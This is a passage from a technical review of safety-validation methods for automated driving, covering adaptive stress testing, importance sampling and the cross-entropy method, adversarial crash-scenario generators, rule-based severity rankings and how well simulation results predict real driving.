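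To reduce repeated failures, they add a reward for novelty. The algorithm compares two paths by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distance between corresponding segments. The reward for a new failure increases with the distance between its path and those of the best failures so far. With this reward, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the first too closely. The measure compares only positions, not causes, so a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car from a new direction also counts as novel.

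They exclude unavoidable crashes using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a safe distance and a proper response when the distance becomes too small. For two cars with the same speed and brakes, the safe distance is roughly how far the follower travels before it reacts. A crash counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. The car was blameless in most crashes found with the standard reward, but with the new one it behaved improperly in every crash, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

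These rules cover only the car's response after the situation has become dangerous, so a car that approached a crossing too fast may still pass them if it then braked as hard as it could.

Another way to find avoidable failures is to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters and rewarded the search for finding near collisions that happened with one system but not the other. A near collision with ACAS X was probably avoidable if TCAS keeps the aircraft apart in nearly the same encounter. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 runs, from ten encounters, in which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it found 39 runs, from 22 encounters, in which only TCAS failed. In one of the 28, ACAS X alerted the pilots later than TCAS did. Its later alerts normally spare pilots unnecessary alarms.

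Dividing crashes into avoidable and unavoidable works better for counting failures than for measuring harm. A car that can't avoid a collision may still be able to halve its speed, and a search that discards unavoidable crashes will miss the cases where the car failed to do so. A severity-weighted search could score each crash by how much more harm the system under test causes than a good reference driver would in the same situation. A pedestrian walking into a stopped car would then score zero, and an unavoidable crash in which the car brakes too late would be scored by the extra impact speed.

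### Rain on the lidar

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) apply adaptive stress testing to perception itself in *How Do We Fail?*. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes and added simulated rain, which removes some lidar points, shifts others and creates false reflections. The system under test combined the PointPillars detector, a tracker and a program that predicts where other vehicles will go. They counted a failure when the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or when even the best of the five most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's actual position. They ignored failures that also occurred without rain.

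| Test | Scenes with a failure, adaptive stress testing | Scenes with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain (20 to 40 mm per hour) | 51% | 25% |
| Lighter rain (5 to 15 mm per hour) | 32% | 22% |
| Lighter rain, prediction failures only | 29% | 22% |

An adversarial attack that removes the lidar points the detector relies on most caused failures in 69% of scenes. But it works on one frame at a time and removes far more of a vehicle's points than rain would. In a simpler test on a single vehicle, the attack removed 112 points over several frames, and the detector never found the vehicle. Adaptive stress testing removed 15 points from one frame. This rotated the detected vehicle by almost 180 degrees, so the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the wrong way. Each point in that test had an independent 10% chance of disappearing, so this failure, with 97 fewer points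 removed, is about 10⁹² times as likely as the attack's.

The attack also found no prediction failures, because a system that has lost a vehicle makes no prediction for it. Prediction failures may matter more to the planner. In one scene, the ego vehicle was waiting at a light when the car to its left pulled away. The simulated rain made that car appear to turn across the ego vehicle's path, which could cause needless hard braking.

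Delecki and colleagues rank failures by likelihood alone, and their test has no planner to show which ones would change how the car drives.

### Closing speed as the cost

In a 2021 risk assessment, Moss and colleagues at Stanford measured the severity of each failure that adaptive stress testing found by the closing speed at impact. They tested three driver models with noisy sensors in six scenarios, including a pedestrian crossing and a sudden stop on a highway. The Intelligent Driver Model and the Princeton model follow simple rules for keeping their distance. The third model uses model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. The table gives averages over all scenarios, with speeds in the simulator's units.

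| | Intelligent Driver Model | Princeton model | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of simulations that failed | 88% | 72% | 33% |
| Mean closing speed | 1.05 | 0.93 | 2.46 |
| CVaR of closing speed | 1.39 | 1.17 | 4.06 |
| Highest closing speed | 1.52 | 1.30 | 5.60 |
| Overall risk, failure measures weighted by 10 | 74 | 49 | 39 |
| Overall risk, equal weights | 13 | 10 | 23 |

Predictive control failed least often but crashed hardest, so whether it ranks as the safest or the most dangerous of the three depends on the weights given to likelihood and severity. Moss and colleagues deliberately left this model untuned to show such a conflict, and they suggest that it crashed harder because nothing limited its acceleration.

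The overall risk score is the area of a shape on a circular plot of seven measures, including the likelihood of the most probable failure and the number of attempts before the first failure. That area is hard to interpret because it depends on the units of each measure and on the order of the measures around the circle, since neighbouring values are multiplied. By a rough estimate of expected harm, the failure rate times the mean closing speed, the Princeton model is the safest at 0.67, followed by predictive control at 0.81 and the remaining system at 0.92.

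Even this estimate would be a misleading forecast, because the failure rates come from a search that tries to cause failures. Moss and colleagues also tested a better search, which completes its runs with a policy already trained to cause crashes. In the highway scenario, it raised the failure rate of the same Intelligent Driver Model from 7.5% to between 98% and 100%. The rates are therefore comparable across models only if the search works equally well on each one. An estimate of real risk would also need importance weights to correct for the search.

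### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method improves a proposal in rounds until it produces failures often enough to estimate their probability. Innes and Ramamoorthy use it for their emergency-braking car. Their proposal is a small neural network that takes the distance between the cars and returns the probability that the detector finds the car ahead. At first, it imitates the perception error model. Each round then has four steps:

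1. Simulate 100 rollouts with the current proposal.
2. Sort them by robustness and select the worst few, at most 5%, even if none of them is a crash. Once more rollouts than that violate the requirement, select all the violations.
3. Weight each selected rollout by p/q, its probability under the error model divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Train the network to make the selected rollouts more likely, with the most attention to those with the highest weights.

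The selected rollouts become more dangerous with each round, so the method can start from a proposal whose rollouts never crash. After ten rounds, Innes and Ramamoorthy ran another 100 rollouts to estimate the probability of a crash.

Each weight is a product of 100 ratios, one per frame, so the weights can differ enormously, and training may in effect depend on only one rollout. To reduce these differences, Innes and Ramamoorthy raised the weights to the power of 0.1 during training, which turns 10⁻²⁰ into 10⁻². They used the true weights for the final estimate.

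The trained proposal left the detector almost as accurate as before while the cars were far apart. It lowered the chance of detection only at distances where a failure to brake would cause a crash. This keeps the rollouts plausible, because they contain few misses that don't affect the outcome.

The choice of robustness measure had little effect on the final estimates. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared the smallest distance in a rollout with two measures that also account for how long the cars stay close. The selected rollouts differed in the early rounds, but the final estimates all lay between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

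The method so far estimates only the probability of a crash. To aim it at expected harm, a tester would multiply each weight in step 3 by the cost of the rollout, which steers the proposal towards q*. The sorting in step 2 would also need a measure that distinguishes between collisions, such as closing speed.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Innes and Ramamoorthy compared their adaptive proposal with plain simulation and with a hand-made proposal that detects the car ahead in each frame with 50% probability.

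| Method | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Coin toss, more rollouts | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

No crashes occurred in 10,000 plain simulations, which suggests only that the crash probability is below about 3 in 10,000. All the other estimates in the table are compatible with that limit. But the estimates from the coin toss and the adaptive proposal differ by a factor of about 10³³, even though importance sampling is right on average with either.

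The reason is that the coin toss adds dozens of unnecessary misses to every crash. Suppose a crash requires misses in five particular frames out of 100, and each frame has an independent 1% chance of a miss. The true probability of a crash is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. The coin toss produces a crash in one rollout out of 32, but it also produces misses in about half of the other 95 frames. Each miss multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each detection multiplies it by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With roughly equal numbers of both, those 95 frames multiply the weight by about 10⁻⁶⁷.

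This factor averages exactly 1, but only because of rollouts that almost never appear. A rollout in which the coin toss gives a detection of the car in all 95 harmless frames has a factor of about 10²⁸ and a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸. A tester who runs even a million rollouts will not see one, so the estimate is almost always far too low.

Adding rollouts improves the estimate slowly, because a new rollout only occasionally has fewer pointless misses. With ten times as many rollouts, Innes and Ramamoorthy's coin-toss estimate rose by a factor of about 18,000. An estimate that keeps rising as the sample grows suggests that the sample still lacks the most important failures.

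The standard error does not reveal this problem. It was 18% of the estimate for the coin toss with 100 rollouts and 76% for the adaptive proposal. The coin-toss estimate was worse but looked more precise, because the standard error is calculated only from the rollouts that were sampled.

The adaptive estimate is more believable because its crashes are about 10⁶⁹ times as likely under the error model as those of the coin toss. But nobody knows the true value, because at a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, plain simulation would need about 200 trillion rollouts to produce one crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy had to judge the proposals by how often they produced crashes and how likely those crashes were, and a proposal could do well on both while missing a whole type of crash.

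Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, demonstrate this on a pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. It fails in about 1 in 40,000 to 50,000 runs, often enough to establish the true rate with five million plain simulations. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, with a single proposal, underestimated the failure rate by about half, partly because it tended to learn only one direction. They then trained several proposals at once, let each specialise, and divided p by the average of all the proposals' probabilities. Their best method reduced the average error to about 10%. They warn that their methods fail when there are many disturbances to control at each step.

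Missing one type of failure can distort the estimate of expected harm far more than the estimate of the failure rate. A proposal that finds failures of type A but misses those of type B captures 99% of the probability of failure but only 9% of the expected harm. A tester can reduce this risk by training several proposals from different starting points, including at least one on severe failures only, and checking whether their estimates agree.

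Even a perfect calculation would give only the probability of a crash under the perception error model. Because that model leaves out lasting causes of missed detections, such as glare, the real probability could be far higher than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Rare-event methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to learn the full range of failures with diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into realistic samples step by step. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method at a junction. The cross-entropy method produced too many failures of a rare type and too few of some common ones. On a measure of how well the generated failures match the true ones, the diffusion model scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method 0.64. The diffusion model still missed a few very rare failures, in which the vehicles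 moved sideways in an unusual way.

Diffusion models can also miss whole types of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses one to generate observation errors that make a car collide with another at a junction. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent than those with vehicles from other directions, and soon crowded them out of the training data. The researchers had to train a separate model for each direction. If the rarer collisions had also been more violent, weighting the training data by severity would have been another remedy.

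*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests the planner of a commercial self-driving lorry instead of simple driver models. Both adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based sampler found failures where plain simulation found none. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which extracts the main patterns in a set of data, to find sensor errors that the failures had in common. They could reproduce the failures in other scenarios by adding these errors, which gives engineers a fault to investigate.

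Searches can miss failures in language models as well as in vehicles. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce harmful text, warns that a proposal distribution can produce rare events more often and still give a useless estimate if it seldom produces the ones that make up much of the true probability.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed margin of error for a limited number of samples. It discusses tools such as Hoeffding's inequality, which requires an upper limit on what a single sample can contribute. In the coin-toss example with five critical frames, one crash could have a weight of 5 × 10¹⁹, so the guaranteed margin would be far too wide to be useful. One remedy is to draw half of the rollouts from the normal distribution and half from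 the proposal, and to calculate the weights for the mixture, so that no weight can exceed 2. Even then, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 0.03 for 10,000 rollouts, which is too large to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁵.

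## Searching traffic scenarios for severe outcomes

A tester can also look for failures by changing the traffic instead of the perception. In the braking example, the search could vary how hard the car ahead brakes, or add a third car that cuts into the gap. The search can use severity in three ways. If severity is the objective, the search looks for the fastest collision, which may well be one that no driver could prevent. If it is a constraint, the search excludes collisions below a set speed and can then look for the most realistic of the rest. If it is a ranking, the search orders the finished runs by severity and can then try more scenes like the worst ones.

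### A minimum impact speed for each type of crash

*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses severity as a constraint. Its generator steers one vehicle, the adversary, into the ego vehicle, while all other vehicles drive normally and react. It uses flow matching, which trains a neural network to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. Here the data are a vehicle's accelerations and turning rates over the next 3.2 seconds.

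A selector first picks the adversary and one of four crash types: rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on. It scores each combination by how close the vehicle is, how well its position and heading suit the crash type, and how well the road layout does. The generator then imposes three conditions on the predicted moment of impact. The right parts of the vehicles must touch, the angle between them must fit the crash type, and the closing speed must reach a minimum. The minimum is 2 metres per second for a rear-end crash, 1 for a side crash, 4 for a cut-in and 7 for a head-on crash. The generator measures how far a plan falls short by

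shortfall = max(0, minimum closing speed − predicted closing speed)

Suppose a plan for a head-on crash has the adversary moving at 3 metres per second and the ego vehicle at 2. Their closing speed is 5 metres per second, which is 2 below the required speed, so the adversary has to arrive 2 metres per second faster. After each of the 20 steps that turn noise into a plan, the generator calculates how the three conditions depend on every planned acceleration and turn. It then makes approximately the smallest change to the plan that satisfies the conditions.

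This worked much better than adding a cost term that rewards collisions. On nuScenes, the network alone caused a collision in 8.2% of runs. The cost term raised this to 10.2%, and the constraints raised it to 46.4%. The next table compares CCFM with three earlier generators in eight-second runs against the same planner.

| Dataset | Generator | Runs with a collision | Mean impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
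| nuScenes | CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.3 |
| nuScenes | STRIVE | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| nuScenes | SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.8 |
| nuScenes | CCFM | 46.4% | 2.8 |
| nuPlan | SAFE-SIM | 42.1% | 2.4 |
| nuPlan | CCFM | 83.1% | 5.2 |

The minimum closing speed contributed little to this result. Without it, CCFM caused collisions in 48.4% of the nuScenes runs at a mean of 2.6 metres per second, so the constraint raised the mean by only 0.2 metres per second. One reason is that the constraints apply to the adversary's plan, but the ego vehicle replans twice a second and may brake. The minimum for head-on crashes was also physically unreachable 39% of the time. The minimums are also low. On Wang's injury curve for all US crashes, a head-on crash at 7 metres per second between equally heavy cars gives an occupant a 0.3% risk of serious injury.

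The formula for rear-end crashes also treats a crash as far too mild when the ego vehicle hits the car ahead. It subtracts the ego vehicle's speed from the adversary's, so the result is positive only if the adversary runs into the ego vehicle from behind. If the ego vehicle hits a stopped car at 8 metres per second, as it might in the braking example, the formula gives −8. The selector similarly favours adversaries behind the ego vehicle. By its equations, a car 15 metres behind scores 0.95 for a rear-end crash, and one 15 metres ahead scores 0.82. This probably helps explain why half of CCFM's collisions hit the ego vehicle's rear, where its planner can do least about them.

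### Ranking runs by the rules they break

In ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues rank 19 rules by severity in seven groups, from avoiding collisions at the top to passenger comfort at the bottom. A run gets a higher error value if it breaks higher-ranked rules. Each scene is a short program in Scenic, a language that describes traffic with ranges instead of fixed values. In one program, another car approaches a junction at 7 to 10 metres per second, and the ego vehicle brakes when anything comes within a distance of 10 to 20 metres.

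The falsifier picks values from these ranges, simulates the scene, checks the run against the rules and uses the result to choose the next values. It chooses them with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that balances promising choices against seldom-tried ones, much as the tree search in adaptive stress testing does. Each scene gets 30 runs of about 20 seconds.

The benchmark has 200 common scenes, chosen to differ as much as possible, and 27 near-accidents. A language model wrote the near-accidents in Scenic from California collision reports, and most needed only minor corrections by hand. Chang and colleagues tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning and a rule-based agent that follows a given path. In the table, an error value of 1 means the run broke every rule.

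| Scenes | Agent | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians | learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
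| Near-accidents, with vulnerable road users | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accidents, with vulnerable road users | learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

Nearly every run breaks some rule, so the share of runs with a violation does little to distinguish the two agents. In near-accidents between vehicles, their shares differ by less than three percentage points, but the rule-based agent's average error value is almost twice the learned agent's. The learned agent does worse in common scenes and better in near-accidents, so which agent is safer by this measure depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

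The ranking also depends on how engineers formalise each rule. Chang and colleagues tested this on 92 traffic situations in which people had compared pairs of possible drives. In 81% of pairs, their rules ranked the drive that most people preferred above the other. That is close to the practical limit, since a typical participant agreed with the majority about 84% of the time. They then changed one definition at a time.

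| Change | Pairs with a new preference | Pairs decided by a different rule | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all clearance violations instead of taking the largest | 6 | 1 | 80.9% |
| Define "in front" and "beside" by the car's heading, not its future path | 23 | 251 | 81.6% |
| Require only the car's centre to be on the correct side of the road | 69 | 171 | 79.0% |

The second definition hardly changed agreement with people, but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 pairs. An engineer who uses the deciding rule to choose what to repair could therefore work on a different fault, even though the ranking looks almost the same. The test compared drives in the collection, so it does not show whether the order of the two agents would change.

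### Hazards edited into recorded scenes

Simulated scenes may not look realistic enough to test camera-based planners, so *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edits hazards into real nuScenes images. A vision-language model selects suitable scenes and instructs an image editor to add hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface. A model then reviews the result. The benchmark contains 3,181 edited scenes. People checked 168 of them and judged 163 acceptable.

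The recorded driver's path may run straight through the new hazard, so it can't serve as the correct answer. Luo and colleagues instead mark a risk region on the ground and measure three things separately:

- whether the planned path enters the region
- how much clearance the path keeps, as a share of the required distance (zero if it enters the region, at most 100%)
- how far the path moves, on average, when the hazard appears

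All seven planners tested entered the region in at least 78% of scenes; the table shows four of these planners. Dividing the average clearance by the share of paths that stay outside the region gives the average clearance on those paths alone.

| Planner | Paths that enter the region | Average clearance, all paths | Average clearance, paths that stay out | Average shift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
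| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% | 1.57 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% | 2.20 |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 57% | 1.40 |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% | 1.25 |

The separate measures reveal different faults. ST-P3 usually fails to avoid the hazard, but when it succeeds, it leaves almost the full distance. OmniDrive often passes too close even when it avoids the hazard. Impromptu VLA changes its path the most but is not the safest, so a larger change of path does not necessarily make driving safer.

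None of the three measures captures severity. A path that enters the region at walking pace counts the same as one that crosses it at full speed, and hitting a pedestrian counts the same as driving over damaged road. The test is also open-loop, and the car already has its recorded speed when the hazard appears, so some hazards may be too close to avoid.

### Choosing who could cause the crash

Most generators must decide which road user to turn into a threat. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a recorded drive in which nothing went wrong and look for the road user whose behaviour kept it safe, such as a driver who waited at a junction. For vehicles on crossing paths, they calculate

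danger = relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5 seconds)

A car with a relative speed of 15 metres per second that would reach the crossing point 2 seconds after the ego vehicle scores 6. A car with a relative speed of 8 metres per second that would arrive half a second after it scores 8, so the generator picks the second car. For vehicles in the same lane, the score is the closing speed divided by the smallest distance. This score can miss the car ahead in the braking example, because it is zero while both cars travel at the same speed.

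The generator then removes the safety margin by drawing the chosen vehicle towards the crossing point and gradually reducing the difference in arrival times to zero, while the other vehicles respond as they normally would. In the last part of ten-second runs on 100 nuScenes scenes, the collision rate was 22.7%, compared with 15.3% for STRIVE and 12.3% for CCDiff. Vehicles also stayed closer to their recorded paths, deviating by 1.88 metres on average, compared with 2.72 for STRIVE and 2.09 for CCDiff. The collision rates count the most dangerous of 16 attempts per scene. If every attempt had the same independent chance of a collision, 22.7% would mean about 1.6% per attempt.

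Jing and colleagues also tested the choice of vehicle by itself, keeping the rest of the generator the same.

| How the generator chose the vehicle | Average deviation from the recording (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Danger score | 0.72 | 11.0% |
| Distance | 1.00 | 9.5% |
| At random | 1.02 | 10.0% |
| Time to collision | 1.04 | 8.0% |

The choice of vehicle had no clear effect on the number of collisions, since the difference between 11% and 10% is a single crash in 100 scenes. The choice mainly affected realism, because a vehicle that would not otherwise have met the ego vehicle has to behave oddly to hit it.

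*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model on 1,500 examples to suggest a crash type, one adversary that may hit the ego vehicle, and up to two supporting vehicles that restrict the ego vehicle's escape without touching it. In the braking example, the car ahead would be the adversary, and a car alongside could block the next lane. A separate program generates 32 paths for each vehicle and selects from those that pass checks on traffic rules and physical limits.

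The supporting vehicles have to stay clear because a pile-up is hard to interpret. Without the language model and the limit to one colliding vehicle, the generator caused a collision with the ego vehicle in 93.0% of scenes, but several vehicles were involved in 43.6% of scenes. The full method caused a collision with the ego vehicle in 92.6% of scenes, with no multiple collisions.

These success rates come from runs in which the ego vehicle follows its recorded path and cannot react. Against a driver trained by reinforcement learning, the rate fell to 39.0%. Wang and colleagues raise such rates by retrying after a failure. For instance, if the ego vehicle escaped by braking early, the next attempt delays the threat. With up to five retries, the collision rate against the Intelligent Driver Model rose from 47.4% to 55.4%. The rate therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed as well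 as on the driver.

### Language models as falsifiers

A language model can also take over the search itself. In the tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, each prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent attempts with their robustness. It also gives the moment when the margin was smallest and the system's output at that moment. The model proposes one new input at a time, the tool simulates it, and the search stops at the first violation.

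The tests covered 21 requirements from the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks, with ten trials each. The language model had at most 100 simulations per trial, while the older tools had 1,500. It came first on 12 requirements and tied for first on two, ranked by the number of successful trials and then by the number of simulations. The table compares it with FReaK, which learns a simplified model of the system and searches that model. FReaK was the best older tool on these four requirements. The averages cover only successful trials.

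| Requirement | Language model: successes | Simulations | FReaK: successes | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, speed limit | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 4.8 |
| Cars following each other, CCx | 10 of 10 | 9.0 | 10 of 10 | 110.5 |
| Cars following each other, CC4 | 5 of 10 | 58.6 | 10 of 10 | 176.7 |
| Steam condenser | 0 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 45.1 |

The smaller limit may have prevented the language model from succeeding more often on CC4, where FReaK needed more than 100 simulations on average. The language model never found a violation for four requirements, including the one for the steam condenser. Two of the four concern gears, where robustness stays the same over wide ranges of inputs, so the model can't tell whether it is getting closer to a violation.

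Naming the inputs in the prompt made a large difference. On the gearbox speed limit, a smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one trial when the prompt only numbered the inputs. When the prompt named them and stated the requirement, the model needed 1.4 simulations on average and always succeeded. This is promising for traffic scenes, whose inputs have descriptive names such as "speed of the car ahead". But the strongest model took 82 seconds per attempt on the gearbox, long enough for about four ScenicRules runs, so using it saves time only if each simulation is slow.

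To search for severe crashes, a tester could let the loop continue after the first violation and put the impact speed of each attempt in the prompt.

### Collision rates, plausibility and fault

Most of these papers judge a generator mainly by how often it causes a collision. The main results of CounterScene and KG-ASG include no impact speeds. CCFM's results show that the collision rate can be misleading. When its generator always aimed for a cut-in, it caused fewer collisions than with the selector (40.0% compared with 46.4%), but at a higher mean speed (4.4 metres per second compared with 2.8). Multiplying the rate by the mean speed gives 1.76 for the cut-in setting and 1.30 for the selector. A tester who wants severe crashes should therefore prefer the cut-in setting, even though few of its crashes were cut-ins.

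The mean impact speed is also insufficient on its own. CCFM's impact speeds have a mean of 2.8 metres per second and a standard deviation of 4.9, so a few fast crashes probably account for much of the mean. CVaR would describe those crashes better.

A generated crash is also of little use if no real driver would behave that way. Jing and colleagues argue that implausible crashes inflate collision rates but teach engineers little, because a competent planner would never meet them in practice. The usual safeguard is to measure how far vehicles stray from their recorded paths, how often they leave the road, and whether they accelerate and brake like real ones. But averaging over all vehicles can hide one that drives implausibly. In CCFM's tests, vehicles deviated from their recorded paths by 5.9 metres on average, while the adversary, the vehicle that the generator steers into a crash, deviated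 by 12.0 metres and left the road in 10% of the collisions. The acceleration check covers only the other vehicles.

Filters are stricter because they reject implausible paths instead of averaging over them. Without filters, KG-ASG succeeded in 96.2% of scenes, but acceleration exceeded physical limits in 58.8%. With filters for traffic rules and physics, it still succeeded in 92.4%, and the share with excessive acceleration fell to 13.0%. Excessive sideways acceleration remained in 19.4%, so some filtered scenes still contain motion that a real car could not perform.

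Jing and colleagues also propose hard braking by the ego vehicle as a sign of a good test, because it suggests that the planner detected a real threat. This is useful because it counts near misses, which a collision rate excludes. However, their own generator, CounterScene, does not clearly do better on this measure. On nuPlan, it forced hard braking in 15.5% to 17.6% of runs, compared with 15.6% to 17.2% for CCDiff.

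Plausible crashes can still be entirely the other driver's fault. Wang and colleagues ensure that each crash has one clear cause, which by design is the adversary. Knowing which vehicle hit the ego vehicle does not tell an engineer whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. People seem to take fault into account. In one of Chang and colleagues' situations, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Under the rules, the better choice was an evasive manoeuvre that kept more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

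Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. In their tests with other planners, the collision rate was 51.6% for the Intelligent Driver Model and 36.1% for PDM, which plans more carefully, so some of the crashes were probably avoidable. The comparison can't identify which ones, because the adversary adapts to each planner. A tester could find out by replaying the adversary's recorded movements against a better planner, much as Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters.

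## What a failure found in a test says about real hazards

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in simulators or on recordings. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish between false confidence, when a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, and false alarms, when it fails only in simulation and engineers lose time on a fault of the simulator. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the difference between simulation and reality, only 61 used more than one kind of measurement, such as the realism of the images and the behaviour of the car. Even those don't necessarily show whether a less realistic image changed the outcome of a test.

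### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

The easiest tests to run use recordings, and several groups have measured how well scores on these tests predict driving in a closed loop. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares 45 neural networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. Among the better half of the networks, squared steering error on recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed in CARLA (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one). Of two networks with similar average errors, one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first made a large steering error in a bend, which can cause a crash while barely changing the average.

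In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested detectors instead of whole driving systems. They trained eight types of lidar detector and took each at two stages of training. With each of the 16 in turn, the same simulated car, using the same tracker and planner, drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The driving took three days per detector, compared with about four minutes for the offline scores.

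Two newer studies use scores from NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates a planned four-second path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with closed-loop results for 83 planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

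| Study | Systems compared | Offline score | Correlation with closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* | 45 steering networks | steering error, one camera | 0.39 |
| | | steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Schreier and colleagues | 16 detectors | nuScenes detection score | 0.85 |
| | | average precision | 0.80 |
| | | change in the planned path | 0.78 |
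| Cao and colleagues | 83 planners | NAVSIM-type score, one stage | 0.83 |
| | | the same, two stages | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 planners | distance from the human driver's path | 0.36 |
| | 8 planners | NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| | 8 planners | its collision part only | 0.45 |

Recordings contain only the situations that the human driver got into, whereas a car in a closed loop also gets into situations that its own errors create. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this first among the reasons the two kinds of test disagree. Adding such situations improved the correlation in two of the studies. The 2018 study added images from cameras facing 30 degrees to either side, which look much like the view from a car that has turned off course. Cao and colleagues let the planner drive for four seconds without new observations, then test it again from several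 starting points around the place where the human driver ended up. The points closest to where the planner ended up count most, and the final score is the product of the scores from both stages. This takes 13 runs of the planner per scene, compared with 80 in a closed-loop simulation.

Schreier and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt planner-based scores. The distance between the paths planned from true and from detected objects had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.90 for plain average precision. But that distance is neither PKL nor TIP, and like PKL it ignores how much worse the changed plan is. Chance may also explain some of the differences. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.6 to 0.95. Average precision with more weight on nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of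 0.955, which supports weighting errors by their likely consequences.

The collision part of the NAVSIM score was a poor predictor of driving performance, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but by their own description the driving score used in this comparison omits those penalties, so the cause is unclear. The driving score also reflects more than safety, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. A collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40% at any speed.

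These correlations help a developer choose between detectors or planners. They are much less useful for judging a single failure. For one planner, the decision-value study found that a score that ranked whole detectors well was no better than chance on individual frames. The closed loop was also simulated in all four studies. Cao and colleagues say they don't claim any correlation with real driving. Their 83 planners received the true positions of all objects, so perception errors didn't affect the result.

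### The same obstacles in simulation and reality

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulation with reality using a model car on indoor tracks and a virtual copy of both. They tested an end-to-end system, in which one neural network steers from camera images, and a modular system with a lidar detector, a planner and a controller. They also tested the real car with simulated sensor data, and with real sensor data with virtual objects added (mixed reality). The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

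| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

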